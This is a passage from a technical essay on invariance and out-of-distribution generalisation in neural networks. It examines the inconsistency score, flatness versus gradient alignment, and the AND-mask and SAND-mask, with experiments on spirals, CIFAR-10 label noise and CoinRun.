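The two bowls share a lowest point at which both losses are zero. *Fishr* (2021) analyses a more general case, in which θ* is still a local minimum in every environment but the losses there can differ. Two gaps between the environments then contribute to the score, one in the loss at θ* and one in the curvature around it. For a point θ near the minimum,

L_e′(θ) − L_e(θ*) ≈ [L_e′(θ*) − L_e(θ*)] + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H_e′ (θ − θ*)

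The first bracket does not depend on θ. If the data in one environment are noisier, its loss at θ* is higher, and the score rises even if the model has learned exactly the right relation.

In the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the causal rule has a much higher inconsistency score than the ERM solution. The causal rule, which predicts Y from its cause X1, has errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments, so its score is at least 10. The ERM solution, which relies almost entirely on the effect X2, has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Its score also includes the effect of parameter changes that one environment permits and the other does not, but for a very small ε the total is only about 0.14.

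In this example, the score thus ranks the shortcut far above the mechanism. Since ILC is an average of such scores, it would rank ordinary training above a procedure that reliably found the causal rule. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of invariance only when the mechanism predicts the target about equally well in every environment. This is consistent with the results of Parascandolo and colleagues for the quadratic case, which assume zero loss in both environments.

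### How much of Deutsch's principle the score captures

Parascandolo and colleagues present the score as their formalisation of Deutsch's principle. It fits the myth of the seasons quite well if we treat Greece and Australia as two environments. A storyteller can replace Demeter's grief with Persephone's revenge and still account for the Greek seasons, but the two versions imply different things about Australia. A high score means that some changes like this, which don't worsen the fit in Greece, do worsen it in Australia. With the axis-tilt theory, changing the angle of the tilt spoils the predictions for both places.

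This works only if someone has already collected data in Australia. With a single environment, the only pair is that environment with itself, so the score can never exceed ε, and the myth and the axis-tilt theory would both receive an excellent score. Deutsch's criterion is supposed to rule out the myth before anyone has travelled, because even a Greek who has never left home can see that the details of the story are arbitrary. The inconsistency score replaces that judgement with a second source of data, which makes the criterion measurable but loses much of what made it useful to Deutsch.

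The score also differs from Deutsch's criterion in what is varied. Deutsch varies the content of an explanation, such as the goddess or the marriage contract, and asks whether each part serves a purpose. The score is based on varying the parameters of a network, and a single weight rarely has a meaning of its own. Two networks can make identical predictions and still receive different scores, as in the staircase with separate or shared step heights. One could argue that the shared height is a better explanation because it connects the parts of the staircase. But then the score measures how the network encodes its predictions, and it is unclear how often a good encoding in this sense is a good explanation in Deutsch's.

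The score penalises differences between environments in how much a parameter change affects the loss. A solution can therefore score low without being hard to vary in the ordinary sense. For example, a parameter that has no effect on the loss in either environment can take any value without raising the score. "Varies in the same way everywhere" would describe low-scoring solutions more accurately than "hard to vary".

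### Hard to vary and sharp

That distinction also addresses the objection that a literal reading of "hard to vary" would favour sharp minima. The inconsistency score compares curvatures between environments and ignores their absolute size, so two environments with identical Hessians give a score of ε whether the curvature is 0.001 or 1,000.

The size of the curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled, which is partly arbitrary. In a network that uses ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α doesn't change any output. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, trained a small ReLU network to separate concentric circles and then rescaled it this way with α from 0.1 to 10. The sharpness measures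 behind two common training methods, SAM and ASAM, changed considerably, even though the network still computed the same function.

The inconsistency score would not change under such a rescaling. Stretching a parameter by some factor divides its curvature by the square of that factor in both environments, so the ratio stays the same. More generally, the score is defined only in terms of losses and continuous paths, so any smooth and reversible relabelling of the parameters leaves it unchanged. This is an advantage over sharpness as an interpretation of Deutsch's phrase.

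### Flatness and alignment in one formula

Ballas and Diou argue that flatness and gradient agreement are separate requirements and that good performance on new environments needs both. Their theorem treats environments as random draws from a distribution P. The population risk R(θ) is the average loss over all the environments in P, and θ* is now the point that minimises it. Training sees only K environments and finds the minimum of their average loss, to which the theorem then adds random noise with variance σ² in every parameter. The noise stands for imperfections such as noisy optimisation or limited numerical precision. The expected excess risk, meaning how much higher R is at the resulting point than at θ*, is approximately

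tr(H⁻¹Σ_g) / (2K) + σ² tr(H) / 2

H is the average Hessian over the environments in P, and Σ_g is the covariance matrix of their gradients, both evaluated at θ*. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The remaining error terms shrink faster as K grows and σ falls.

With one parameter, curvature h and gradient variance s², the formula becomes s²/(2Kh) + σ²h/2. The environments' gradients average to zero at θ*, but individual gradients may be nonzero. A gradient of a given size moves the minimum further when the curvature is small, so the first term, the alignment term, grows as h shrinks. The second term, the curvature term, grows with h because noise in the parameter raises the loss more when the curvature is large.

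In the proof, a small displacement δ from θ* raises the risk by about ½δᵀHδ. The average gradient ĝ of the K training environments is not exactly zero at θ*, which shifts the minimum by about −H⁻¹ĝ. Substituting this shift for δ gives an excess risk of ½ĝᵀH⁻¹ĝ. Because the environments are independent, ĝ has covariance Σ_g/K, and averaging the excess risk gives the alignment term. Averaging ½ξᵀHξ over the noise ξ gives the curvature term.

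To show that neither tr(H) nor tr(H⁻¹Σ_g) limits the other, Ballas and Diou use losses of the form ½θᵀAθ + b_eᵀθ. The matrix A sets the curvature and is the same for all environments, while the vectors b_e set the disagreement between their gradients, so one can choose the two independently. For example, suppose there are two parameters, each with a curvature of 0.005, and two equally likely environments with b_e = (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then tr(H) is 0.01, but tr(H⁻¹Σ_g) is 200. If the curvature is instead 50 and b_e = (±1/√2, 0), tr(H) is 100 and tr(H⁻¹Σ_g) is 0.01.

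A second example has an invariant feature and a shortcut. The label y is +1 or −1. The invariant feature equals y on average but is very noisy, while the shortcut is almost exactly 2y in one environment and −2y in the other. The average loss of a linear model has a curvature of 10 along the invariant feature's weight and 4.01 along the shortcut's, so a preference for flat directions would favour the shortcut. The minimum of the average loss has a weight of 0.1 on the invariant feature and 0 on the shortcut. But within each environment, the best model relies almost entirely on the shortcut, with a weight of about 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other.

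But that preference depends partly on the choice of units. Dividing the invariant feature by 10 would reduce its curvature from 10 to 0.1 and make it the flat direction, although the model could still make the same predictions. Unlike the alignment term, the curvature term depends on units in this way because the theorem adds noise of the same size to every parameter, whatever its scale. If σ is zero, the curvature term disappears and the formula gives no reason to prefer flat minima. The argument that flatness is necessary therefore depends on whether this noise realistically describes trained networks.

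The inconsistency score is surprisingly high for the same example, given that the solution ignores the shortcut completely. At θ*, the minimum of the average loss, the loss is 0.45 in both environments. Increasing the shortcut's weight from 0 to about 0.9 leaves the loss at 0.45 in the first environment but raises it to about 3.7 in the second. A path of constant loss in the first environment connects the two settings, so the score is at least 3.2. The score is high because θ* is not a minimum of either environment's own loss, contrary to the assumption behind the quadratic analysis.

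In the two-bowl example of Parascandolo and colleagues, the inconsistency score is 20ε, but Σ_g and the alignment term are zero because both gradients are zero at the shared minimum. The alignment term measures whether the environments have their minima in the same place. The score also responds to differences in the shape of the loss around a shared minimum, and these differences are what distinguish a patchwork solution from a real mechanism.

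Ballas and Diou acknowledge that their result is local. A deep network may have many points where the average gradient is zero, and the theorem does not predict which one training will reach. They also describe the theorem as motivation for their training method, SAGE, because they have not proved that either part of the method reduces the corresponding term. The theorem also requires the average loss to curve upwards in every direction at θ*. A ReLU network does not meet this condition, because rescaling its layers moves the parameters without changing the loss.

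The assumption that matters most for shortcuts is that new environments come from the same distribution, P, as the training environments. Suppose P contains only chess books with red arrows and chess books with handwritten notes. A model that follows whichever of the two it finds has zero loss on every book P can produce, so its excess risk before the noise is added is zero. A book with neither arrows nor notes lies outside P, so the theorem does not cover the model's performance on it.

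## The spirals experiment and the AND-mask

Following the geometric mean of two environments' gradients slows training near a shared minimum wherever their curvatures differ. Parascandolo and colleagues saw four obstacles to using the geometric mean with a real network and arrived at the AND-mask by working around them.

### From a geometric mean to a sign test

As with the chess books, the geometric mean is undefined when gradients have opposite signs, and a zero gradient in one environment stops a parameter from updating. The product of many small numbers can also become too small for a computer to store accurately, so a program has to add logarithms instead, which takes more time.

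The remaining obstacle is the optimiser. Many networks are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. If the geometric mean shrinks a parameter's gradient to a fifth at every step, the running estimate also shrinks to a fifth, and the parameter moves about as far as it would have without the shrinking. Under Adam, replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean would therefore change the updates mainly where the geometric mean is exactly zero.

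This suggests a simpler rule. Parascandolo and colleagues keep the ordinary average gradient, which is cheap to compute, and set an entry to zero if the environments disagree too much about its sign. With g_ej for the gradient of environment e's loss with respect to parameter j, the mask is

m_j = 1 if |Σ_e sign(g_ej)| ≥ τd, and m_j = 0 otherwise

where d is the number of environments and τ is the agreement threshold, a number between 0 and 1. The training step becomes

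θ_new = θ − η · (m ⊙ ∇L(θ))

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

The sum of the signs is the number of positive gradients minus the number of negative ones, so τ sets the size of the required majority. With ten environments, τ = 0.6 requires a margin of six, or eight against two, and τ = 0.8 requires nine against one. In general, the share that must agree is (1 + τ)/2. A threshold of 1 requires unanimity, and a threshold of 0 gives ordinary training. With two environments, every threshold above 0 requires unanimity.

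Masking shrinks the update, and Parascandolo and colleagues often found it helpful to compensate by scaling up the surviving entries. In each layer, they multiply these entries by the number of entries in the layer divided by the number that survive. If 50 of a layer's 1,000 weights pass the test, their gradients are multiplied by 20. The researchers suspect that very large layers need a milder rescaling.

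### The two propositions

Proposition 1 gives a convergence guarantee, assuming that the curvature of the pooled loss never exceeds some number K and that the learning rate η is at most 1/K. After k steps on the full data, training has passed through at least one point where the squared length of the masked gradient is at most a constant divided by k.

The proof uses the fact that a masked step still lowers the pooled loss. The mask removes some entries of the gradient, but each remaining entry moves its parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step therefore lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the masked gradient. The loss starts at L(θ₀) and cannot fall below zero, so the reductions over k steps add up to at most L(θ₀), and the smallest of the k squared lengths is at most 2L(θ₀)/(ηk).

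This is a weak guarantee. The argument works for any mask of zeros and ones, including a random one, so it doesn't depend on agreement between environments. The guarantee also allows training to stop at a bad point. If the environments disagree about every parameter at the start, the masked gradient is already zero and the proposition holds, although the model has learned nothing.

Proposition 2 shows how much the mask shrinks the average gradient when the environments share no signal. Suppose there are d environments, and each one's gradient for each of n parameters is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the mask, the average gradient has an expected squared length of n/d, which shrinks slowly as environments are added. With the mask, the expected squared length is at most of order n/c^d for some c between 1 and 2, so it shrinks exponentially.

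The reason is easiest to see with a threshold of 1, where the mask keeps a component only if its gradients have the same sign in all d environments. The signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability of this is 2/2^d, or 1 in 8 for four environments and 1 in 512 for ten. For n parameters, going from four environments to ten reduces the expected squared length of the ordinary average from 0.25n to 0.1n, and that of the masked gradient from about 0.091n to 0.0013n. The masked figures are larger than an eighth and a 512th of the ordinary ones because gradients that all have the same sign do not cancel in the average.

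With a lower threshold, the decay is still exponential if the required majority is a fixed share above one half. In Parascandolo and colleagues' simulations with 3,000 parameters and a required share of 80 per cent, the masked gradient was always exactly zero with more than 100 examples.

Rescaling works against this result. With ten environments and pure noise, about one entry in 512 survives the mask, and rescaling multiplies each surviving entry by about 512. The rescaled step would be far longer than the unmasked one. Adam would limit this, but it is still a good reason to doubt rescaling in layers where few entries survive.

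### Spirals and shortcuts

Parascandolo and colleagues tested whether the mask favours a mechanism over a shortcut by building a dataset in which they controlled both. Each input is a list of 34 numbers, and the label is +1 or −1. Two of the numbers encode the mechanism. They are the coordinates of a point on one of two interlocking spirals, one for each label. The spirals are the same in every environment, but a network needs a winding boundary to separate them.

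The other 32 numbers are the shortcut. Each environment has its own random vector, which appears unchanged in every example with label +1 and with its signs reversed in every example with label −1. There are 32 environments with 1,280 examples each. At test time, every example gets a new random vector unrelated to its label, so a model that relies only on the shortcut scores about 50 per cent.

One linear rule covers all 32 shortcuts, even though each environment has a different one. In 32 dimensions, 32 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so there is a set of weights w whose dot product with every environment's vector is exactly 1. The sign of the dot product of w and the shortcut then gives the correct label for every training example. Training on one environment alone would lead to a boundary based on that environment's own vector, so the shared boundary appears only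 when the data are pooled.

The shortcut meets almost every usual standard for a good solution. Parascandolo and colleagues point out that it is linear, works with small weights, separates the classes by a large margin, tolerates noise in the inputs and is quick to learn. It also reaches perfect accuracy on both the training data and new data from the same environments. A preference for simple, robust or flat solutions would therefore favour it.

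*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the similar point that the shortest rule that fits the training data can fail on other data. In one example, a model classifies graphs in which two nodes are marked. The positive training examples are rings with the marked nodes opposite each other, and the negative ones are pairs of separate rings with one marked node in each. Checking whether the marked nodes are connected is simpler than checking whether they are opposite, and it classifies every training example correctly, but it fails on connected graphs in which the marked nodes are not opposite.

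### Results on the spirals

Parascandolo and colleagues trained fully connected networks with dropout, batch normalisation, and L1 and L2 penalties on the weights, which are all common ways of improving generalisation. They searched over combinations of these methods, network sizes, optimisers and learning rates. No combination did significantly better than chance on the test data.

They also tried two methods that use the environment labels. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network is trained to identify the environment from the first network's internal representation, while the first is trained to predict the label and make the environment hard to identify. DANN also remained at chance. A representation that records only which side of the pooled boundary an example falls on looks the same in every environment, so the second network can't use it to tell the environments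 apart.

IRM, the other method, did not reach perfect test accuracy either. The linear rule, like following the arrows or notes in the chess books, counts as an invariant predictor by IRM's definition, because the weights w give an output of +1 for one label and −1 for the other in all 32 environments. A 33rd random vector would generally rule out such a solution, because 32 weights can't satisfy 33 independent conditions.

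The AND-mask was the only method with perfect test accuracy. Its best configuration used a threshold of 1 and a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. An L1 or L2 penalty made the results more reliable by shrinking the network's initial weights. These weights are random, so some already respond to the shortcut, and the mask only limits how they change.

The shortcuts in this dataset fit the assumptions of Proposition 2 closely. Early in training, the sign of the gradient for a first-layer weight on a shortcut input depends largely on the sign of that entry in the environment's vector. These signs are independent across environments, so the chance that all 32 agree is 2/2³², or about one in two billion. The experiment thus shows that the mask works against shortcuts that are unrelated across environments, but it does not test shortcuts that point the same way in every environment.

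Parascandolo and colleagues also measured which signals the mask lets through. In a randomly initialised network with 16 environments, they compared the average gradient on the original data with the gradients on two altered versions. Shuffling the spiral coordinates across examples left only the shortcut signal, and shuffling the shortcut coordinates left only the mechanism signal. Without a mask, the average gradient correlated at about 0.4 with the mechanism-only gradient. The mechanism signal was therefore present from the start, but it was weaker than the shortcut signal.

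As the threshold rose, the correlation with the shortcut gradient fell. When nearly all environments had to agree, most of the components the mask kept carried signal from the mechanism. An opposite mask, which kept only the components on which the environments disagreed, reduced the correlation with the mechanism more sharply. These measurements explain the result better than test accuracy alone, but they describe only the first step of training.

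With enough environments, ordinary training can learn the spirals without the mask. In a comparison based on the best of five runs, it first did so at 1,024 environments. Training made fewer passes through the data as environments were added, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

Geometry explains part of this. With 64 random vectors in 32 dimensions, the chance that one linear rule classifies all of them correctly is exactly one half, and with 100 it is almost zero. Beyond that point, a single straight boundary is no longer enough for the shortcut, so the network has to learn increasingly complicated combinations of vectors. It still learned these instead of the spirals over a wide range of vector counts.

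### Dead zones

The mask's strictness removes shortcuts, but it can also stop useful learning. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "dead zone" for a region where the mask blocks an update because the gradient signs disagree. With d environments there are 2^d combinations of signs, and only two are unanimous. If all combinations were equally likely, the mask would block a parameter's update 99.997 per cent of the time with 16 environments. Proposition 2 uses the same calculation, but here the strictness is a drawback, because a weak signal from the mechanism can look much like noise.

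Suppose each of 32 environments gives the right sign for a mechanism component with probability 0.9, because each estimates its gradient from a limited batch. All 32 are right only 3.4 per cent of the time, so requiring unanimity blocks nearly all of these updates. With a threshold of 0.6, at least 26 environments must agree. About 96 per cent of the mechanism's updates then pass, while a random component passes about once in 1,900 attempts. The lower threshold is clearly better in this calculation, but the best configuration on the spirals used unanimity. The right setting is therefore hard to predict from such estimates.

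Shahtalebi and colleagues illustrate dead zones with two loss landscapes, one per environment, that share a small, shallow minimum. One landscape also has a deep minimum where the other has a shallow maximum, so their average has a second minimum on which the environments do not agree. The AND-mask correctly removes the gradient towards this second minimum, but this leaves a large dead zone with no gradient, and a network that starts there cannot move.

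In practice, momentum can carry a network through such an area, because each optimiser step includes part of the previous ones. A parameter then keeps moving in a direction the environments agreed on several steps earlier, even while the mask blocks its current gradient. On the spirals, Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the AND-mask's accuracy depended strongly on the amount of momentum and that the mask failed without it. The success of the original experiment therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the mask.

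They found two further weaknesses across 20 runs with the best known settings. Accuracy fell when they added noise to the spiral coordinates. The sign test counts a gradient of 0.000001 the same as a gradient of 10, so a tiny disturbance in one environment can flip a sign and block a parameter update even when the gradients in all the other environments are large and agree in sign. Results also varied with the network's random starting weights, because some starting points lie in or near dead zones.

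Another problem is that the mask, unlike a penalty, is not part of the loss that training minimises. Once a network has learned everything the environments agree on, the pooled loss may still be high, and there is no signal to stop training. Shahtalebi and colleagues warn that continued training can then damage the model.

*Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues, 2021) develops a similar mask for image classifiers and a different way to handle blocked weights. Its Agr-Sum method adds up the gradients for each weight on which all environments agree and sets the rest to zero. Agr-Rand does the same, but gives each blocked weight a random update instead of zero, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and scaled to match the typical size of the updates that passed.

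The random pushes keep every weight moving but contain no information about the task. If only one component in eight passes, most of the update's squared length is noise. Mansilla and colleagues nevertheless report that their agreement methods tended to generalise better than ordinary training. They also found that gradients from the same environment were generally more similar than gradients from different ones, which supports the idea that conflicts between gradients carry information about the environment.

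Agreement can also adjust the ordinary gradient instead of filtering it. *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* (2026) tested this while constructing a small set of artificial training images to replace a large dataset. Using the agreement signal alone gave slightly lower accuracy than the baseline on two of the new environments. Adding it to the ordinary gradient, together with a signal specific to each environment, gave the best results on all the new environments. The experiment adjusts image pixels, not network weights, so it is only indirect evidence about masks.

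### The SAND-mask

Shahtalebi and colleagues' own answer to these problems is the smoothed AND-mask, or SAND-mask. It replaces the choice between 0 and 1 with a weight that also depends on how similar the gradients are in size:

m_j = max(0, tanh[(|average sign| − τ) / σ_j²])

σ_j² = variance of the gradients / (average gradient)²

Both the variance and the averages are taken over the environments. The function tanh equals 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large positive values. If the signs agree and the sizes are similar, σ_j² is small and the weight is close to 1. If the sizes differ widely, σ_j² is large and the weight falls towards 0.

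Take three pairs of gradients from two environments, all with an average of 2, and a threshold of 0.9:

| Gradients | σ² | AND-mask | SAND-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.0025 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 and 3.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 |

The SAND-mask thus takes into account the size of the gradients, which the sign test ignores. In the two-bowl example, where the AND-mask changes nothing, the SAND-mask reduces each update to about an eighth of its original size. However, as with the geometric mean, Adam's rescaling largely cancels this reduction if a parameter's weight stays near an eighth for many steps.

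The formula also reduces dead zones less than Shahtalebi and colleagues claim. If the average sign does not exceed the threshold, the weight is exactly zero, so at the same threshold the SAND-mask blocks every parameter that the AND-mask blocks. With two environments and opposite signs, the average sign is zero, and the formula blocks the update at every threshold. It therefore cannot explain their illustration with two landscapes, where the SAND-mask fills the dead zone. Taken literally, the printed formula also blocks every parameter at a threshold of 1, the default in their table of settings. With more than two environments, a lower threshold does reduce the dead zones, but it does so for the AND-mask too.

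They tested both masks on a version of the spirals with 16 environments. Each environment served in turn as the test, and they trained on the other 15. For every method they tried 20 configurations and chose between them in two ways, either by accuracy on held-back data from the training environments or by accuracy on data from the test environment itself. The average test accuracies, in per cent, were:

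| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8 | 94.2 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 89.0 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 |

The SAND-mask did much worse than the AND-mask, which it was meant to improve. When Shahtalebi and colleagues chose its configuration using the training environments, the SAND-mask did no better than guessing. They acknowledge the failure and say it needs further investigation.

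ERM's success in the second column is more likely due to luck than to learning the spirals. If a test environment has a single shortcut vector, as each training environment does in the original dataset, a model that follows the linear rule gets either nearly all of its examples right or nearly all of them wrong, with roughly equal probability. Among 20 configurations, at least one will almost certainly get nearly all of them right, and choosing by test accuracy selects it.

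The detailed results support this explanation. For one environment, ERM scored 33.3 per cent with a standard error of 27.2, exactly what three runs at 0, 0 and 100 per cent would give. The first column is therefore more informative. In that column, the AND-mask scored above 97 per cent on 11 of the 16 environments, far too often to be luck.

In the first column, every method scored between 50 and 53 per cent on one environment, with very little variation between runs. This is what we would expect if that environment's shortcuts were random for each example, as in the original test. If so, the AND-mask failed on the case closest to Parascandolo and colleagues' experiment, scoring 52.6 per cent, or 63.5 per cent when the model was selected on the test environment. It was trained on fewer environments than in the original experiment, but that alone may not explain such a large difference.

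### Dependence on coordinates

Another objection is that the mask's result depends on the coordinates used for the parameters. Suppose two environments have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −0.5). The first components have the same sign and the second components have opposite signs, so a mask that requires all signs to match changes the average gradient from (3, 0.25) to (3, 0).

Now describe the same parameters with axes turned by 45 degrees. A gradient (a, b) becomes ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), which gives:

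| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | (3, 1) | (2.83, 1.41) |
| Second environment | (3, −0.5) | (1.77, 2.47) |
| Components that survive | First only | Both |

All four rotated numbers are positive, so the mask removes nothing. The model, the data and the angle between the gradients are the same, but training takes a different step. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step with either set of axes. The inconsistency score would not change either, because no smooth relabelling of the parameters affects it. The AND-mask is therefore not a direct implementation of the score that motivates it.

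The axes of a neural network are not entirely arbitrary, however. Each weight connects two particular units, and functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, so rotating the weights usually produces a different kind of network. Parascandolo and colleagues also considered cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two whole gradients, but they worked with individual components because cosine similarity gives one number for the entire network and can't show which parts respond to which pattern. Computing it for every pair of examples would also take far more computation.

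*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice of axes can matter in practice. One of its tests is a linear version of the spirals. Five invariant inputs separate two classes by a small margin, and five shortcut inputs separate them by a larger margin, but in a direction that differs between environments. A second version applies the same random rotation to all the inputs, so that every input mixes the invariant features with the shortcuts. For a linear model, this has the same effect on the gradients as rotating the parameters.

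With three environments, the AND-mask had an average test error of about 34 per cent on the original inputs and 47 per cent on the rotated ones, close to the 48 per cent of ordinary training. Its results on the original inputs varied greatly between repetitions. With about six environments, one more than the number of shortcut inputs, both the AND-mask and IRMv1 came close to the best possible result on the original inputs. On the rotated inputs, IRMv1 did as well as before, but the AND-mask did far worse.

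*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) also describes the AND-mask as performing well when the inputs are not mixed. But rotating the inputs does not always hurt it. In Aubin and colleagues' regression task, where some inputs are causes of the target and others are effects, the AND-mask's squared error in the noisiest environment was 20.3 before rotation and 21.5 after. Ordinary training had an error of about 24 with or without rotation, and a model trained on data with randomised shortcuts had an error of about 20.

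The input axes of the original spirals dataset are the best possible for the mask, because two inputs contain only the mechanism and the other 32 contain only the shortcut. Each first-layer weight therefore responds directly to either the mechanism or the shortcut, but not both. In photographs, the same pixel can contribute to both the shape of an animal and the colour of the background, so the mask can work well only if deeper layers have units that separate the two.

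## Treating every example as its own environment

The spirals dataset records which environment each example came from, but most datasets don't. Parascandolo and colleagues suggest that the AND-mask can work without these labels if every training example is treated as a separate environment. They consider this reasonable for photographs, because each one comes from a different physical setting. The mask only has to count signs, so it can handle a large number of environments. DANN has to identify the environment, so it would need 50,000 outputs for CIFAR-10, one for each training image in this standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

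### Cows and grass

Parascandolo and colleagues start from an example in the IRM paper, in which photographs show either a cow or a camel. Grass appears in 80 per cent of the cow pictures in one dataset and 90 per cent in another. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a model can learn to ignore grass because the two percentages differ. Parascandolo and colleagues reply that the first dataset is enough to learn this. All of its cow pictures should contain a cow, but a fifth have no grass, so grass cannot be what makes something a cow.

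They concede that treating every example as its own environment makes the definition of invariance much stricter. If some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, the features of real cows don't predict the label in those pictures, and the method might start to discard them. IRM can tolerate wrong labels as long as they are equally common in every environment.

In a linear classifier with logistic loss and a background feature that is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, the sign of each example's gradient for that feature's weight depends only on whether background and label match, however well the model already fits the example. If they match in 80 per cent of all pictures, 80 per cent of the gradients have one sign and 20 per cent the other. The difference is 0.6, so the mask excludes the feature only if the agreement threshold is above that.

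Coloured MNIST is harder still, because colour matches the pooled training labels 85 per cent of the time and digit shape only 75 per cent. No threshold would block colour without also blocking shape, and some would block only shape.

Without further assumptions, no method could reliably do better from the pooled data. Suppose colour had matched the label 85 per cent of the time in both environments, and shape had matched it 70 per cent of the time in one and 80 per cent in the other. The pooled data would have been identical, but colour would have been the invariant feature. *ZIN* (2022) uses a similar counterexample, with two binary features, to show that learning invariance from pooled data is impossible in general, although IRM finds the right feature when given the environment labels. The cow-and-grass argument avoids this problem only by assuming that the mechanism predicts the label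 without exception.

### Random labels and wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks with standard regularisation can reach nearly 100 per cent training accuracy on images with shuffled labels. No mechanism links these labels to the images, so the network has to memorise each image. Parascandolo and colleagues expected gradients from different images to disagree in this case, and tested whether the AND-mask would prevent memorisation.

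They trained a small residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10 for 80 passes through the data, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Each batch contained 80 images, each treated as an environment. They tried seven thresholds from 0 to 0.8 and ran every combination twice. If the 80 signs for a parameter were independent coin flips, the mask would admit that parameter's update this often:

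| Threshold | Images that must agree, out of 80 | Chance that random signs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 48 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 56 | 0.05% |
| 0.6 or 0.8 | 64 or 72 | practically zero |

At a threshold of 0, the network memorised the random labels. Raising the threshold slightly prevented this, but the network still learned and generalised when trained on the true labels. At higher thresholds, accuracy on the true labels fell for both the training and test images, but more slowly for the test images, until the two were equal. Parascandolo and colleagues take this as a sign that the mask removes patterns specific to the training images first. They report the accuracies as curves and do not give an exact cut-off.

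In a second experiment they shuffled only 25 per cent of the training labels. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the mask, accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, stayed well below chance. This is a good result, because a network that recognises a mislabelled frog will not predict the wrong label. The masked network's test accuracy improved slowly but steadily. The best threshold was 0.2, and the masked network worked best with a learning rate five times that of the ordinary one, probably because the higher rate made up for the blocked updates.

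These experiments are good evidence that the mask hinders memorisation, but weaker evidence that it hinders learning shortcuts, because a wrong label usually affects one image while a shortcut may hold in most of them. In the linear model above, the gradient for the grass would easily pass a threshold of 0.2.

### CoinRun and a mask over time

The third experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. A program generates each level with its own layout and artwork, but the physics and the goal stay the same. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained a strong player by reinforcement learning for 400 million steps on the full range of levels. A second network, a ResNet-18, then learned to imitate it from 1,000 game states in each of 64 levels. The test used 2,000 states, each from a different new level. The loss was the KL divergence,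 which measures how far the imitator's action probabilities are from the player's.

Common software adds up the gradients in a batch before anyone can inspect their signs, so the researchers applied the mask over time instead. Each batch came from a single level, and a running average recorded how consistent each parameter's gradient had been from batch to batch. With g for the current gradient and all operations applied entry by entry, one step of the modified Adam optimiser is

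m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

a ← β₃a + (1 − β₃) · sign(g)

b ← 1 where |a| ≥ τ, and 0 elsewhere

θ ← θ − α · (m · b) / √(v + ε)

Ordinary Adam omits the third and fourth lines and the b in the last, and it usually also corrects m and v for their starting values. The researchers ran an automatic search of 1,024 trials for each method. The five best masked runs had test losses between 0.01652 and 0.01672. The ten best masked runs did better than the ten best runs of ordinary Adam, whose losses appear only in a plot. The comparison uses each run's lowest test loss, so it does not show how well either method would do if one had to choose a run without seeing the new levels.

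The best settings found in the search make the mask fairly lenient. In the best run, β₃ was 0.79, so a sign loses half its weight after about three batches, and the mask effectively compares about five recent levels, not all 64. The threshold was 0.36, which random signs would pass roughly 30 per cent of the time.

The mask can also let a parameter move against the majority of its past gradient signs. If all earlier signs were positive and the newest is negative, a falls from 1 to 0.58, which is still above the threshold. But β₁ was only 0.21, so m depends mostly on the newest gradient, and the parameter moves in the direction that reduces the loss on the newest level. Because each batch came from one known level, the experiment is stronger evidence for using agreement between labelled environments than for using agreement between single examples.

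### What averaging already does

Other researchers had already compared gradients between examples to understand why ordinary training generalises. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, asked how a small gradient step on one example changes the loss on another. If the two gradients are g₁ and g₂ and the step has size ε, the second loss changes by about

−ε · (g₁ · g₂)

If the dot product is positive, the step helps both examples and the pair has positive stiffness. Sign stiffness is the average sign of this product over many pairs, and cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between the gradients.

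In a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, a step on one image at first helped only images of the same class, then increasingly helped other classes as training continued. Once overfitting began, stiffness fell towards zero even within a class. On CIFAR-100, steps transferred better between related classes, such as those in the same broader category, although the training labels did not include those categories. Fort and colleagues found similar stiffness whether they paired two training images, two validation images or one of each. Stiffness is therefore a useful sign of whether learning transfers, but the measurements do not show that raising it would improve generalisation.

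Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed a causal explanation. Suppose two examples a and b can each be fitted in two equally good ways, one of which they share. Their gradients are g_a + g_ab and g_b + g_ab, where the three parts are perpendicular and about equally long, so the sum is

g_a + 2g_ab + g_b

When the gradients of two examples are added, the part they share is twice as strong as the parts they don't, so training changes the network fastest in the direction that helps both examples. With 100 equally long gradients, the squared length of the sum is 100 times that of a single gradient if they are all perpendicular to each other, but 10,000 times if they are identical.

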